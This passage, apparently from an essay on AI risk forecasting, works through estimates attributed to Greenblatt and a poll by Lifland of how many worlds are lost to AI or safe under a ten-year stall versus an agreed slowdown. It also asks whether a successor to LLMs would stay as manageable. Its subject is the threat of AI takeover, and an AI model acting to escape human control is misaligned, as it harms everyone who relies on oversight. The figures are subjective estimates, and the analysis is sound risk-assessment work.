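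In the model, these figures imply that no more than 7% of worlds are lost and no more than 25% are safe, which leaves at least 68% in which effort and time decide the outcome. That is an unusually large share, but it doesn't show that a ten-year stall alone would greatly lower the risk, because Greenblatt's 7% depends on cooperation and a slow takeoff as well as on ten years. In Lifland's poll, which varied only the date of AGI, Greenblatt's estimate was 53% for the late 2020s and 30% for 2040 to 2060. The two sets of numbers come from different years and concern slightly different events, so they can't be compared closely, but they suggest that he would expect a stall to help much less than an agreed slowdown of the same length.

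A reader who is unsure which camp is right might give each row of the table a one-third chance, which would put the risk at 58% with no delay and about 50% after a ten-year stall. If the successor turned a third of the safe worlds into lost ones, the risk after ten years would be 63%, higher than if LLMs had reached AGI on time. The risk would be the same with or without the stall if about a fifth of the safe worlds were lost. Most of this loss comes from the optimist's row, which has the most safe worlds. For an undecided reader, whether the successor keeps the properties that make LLMs seem manageable can therefore matter as much as an extra decade.
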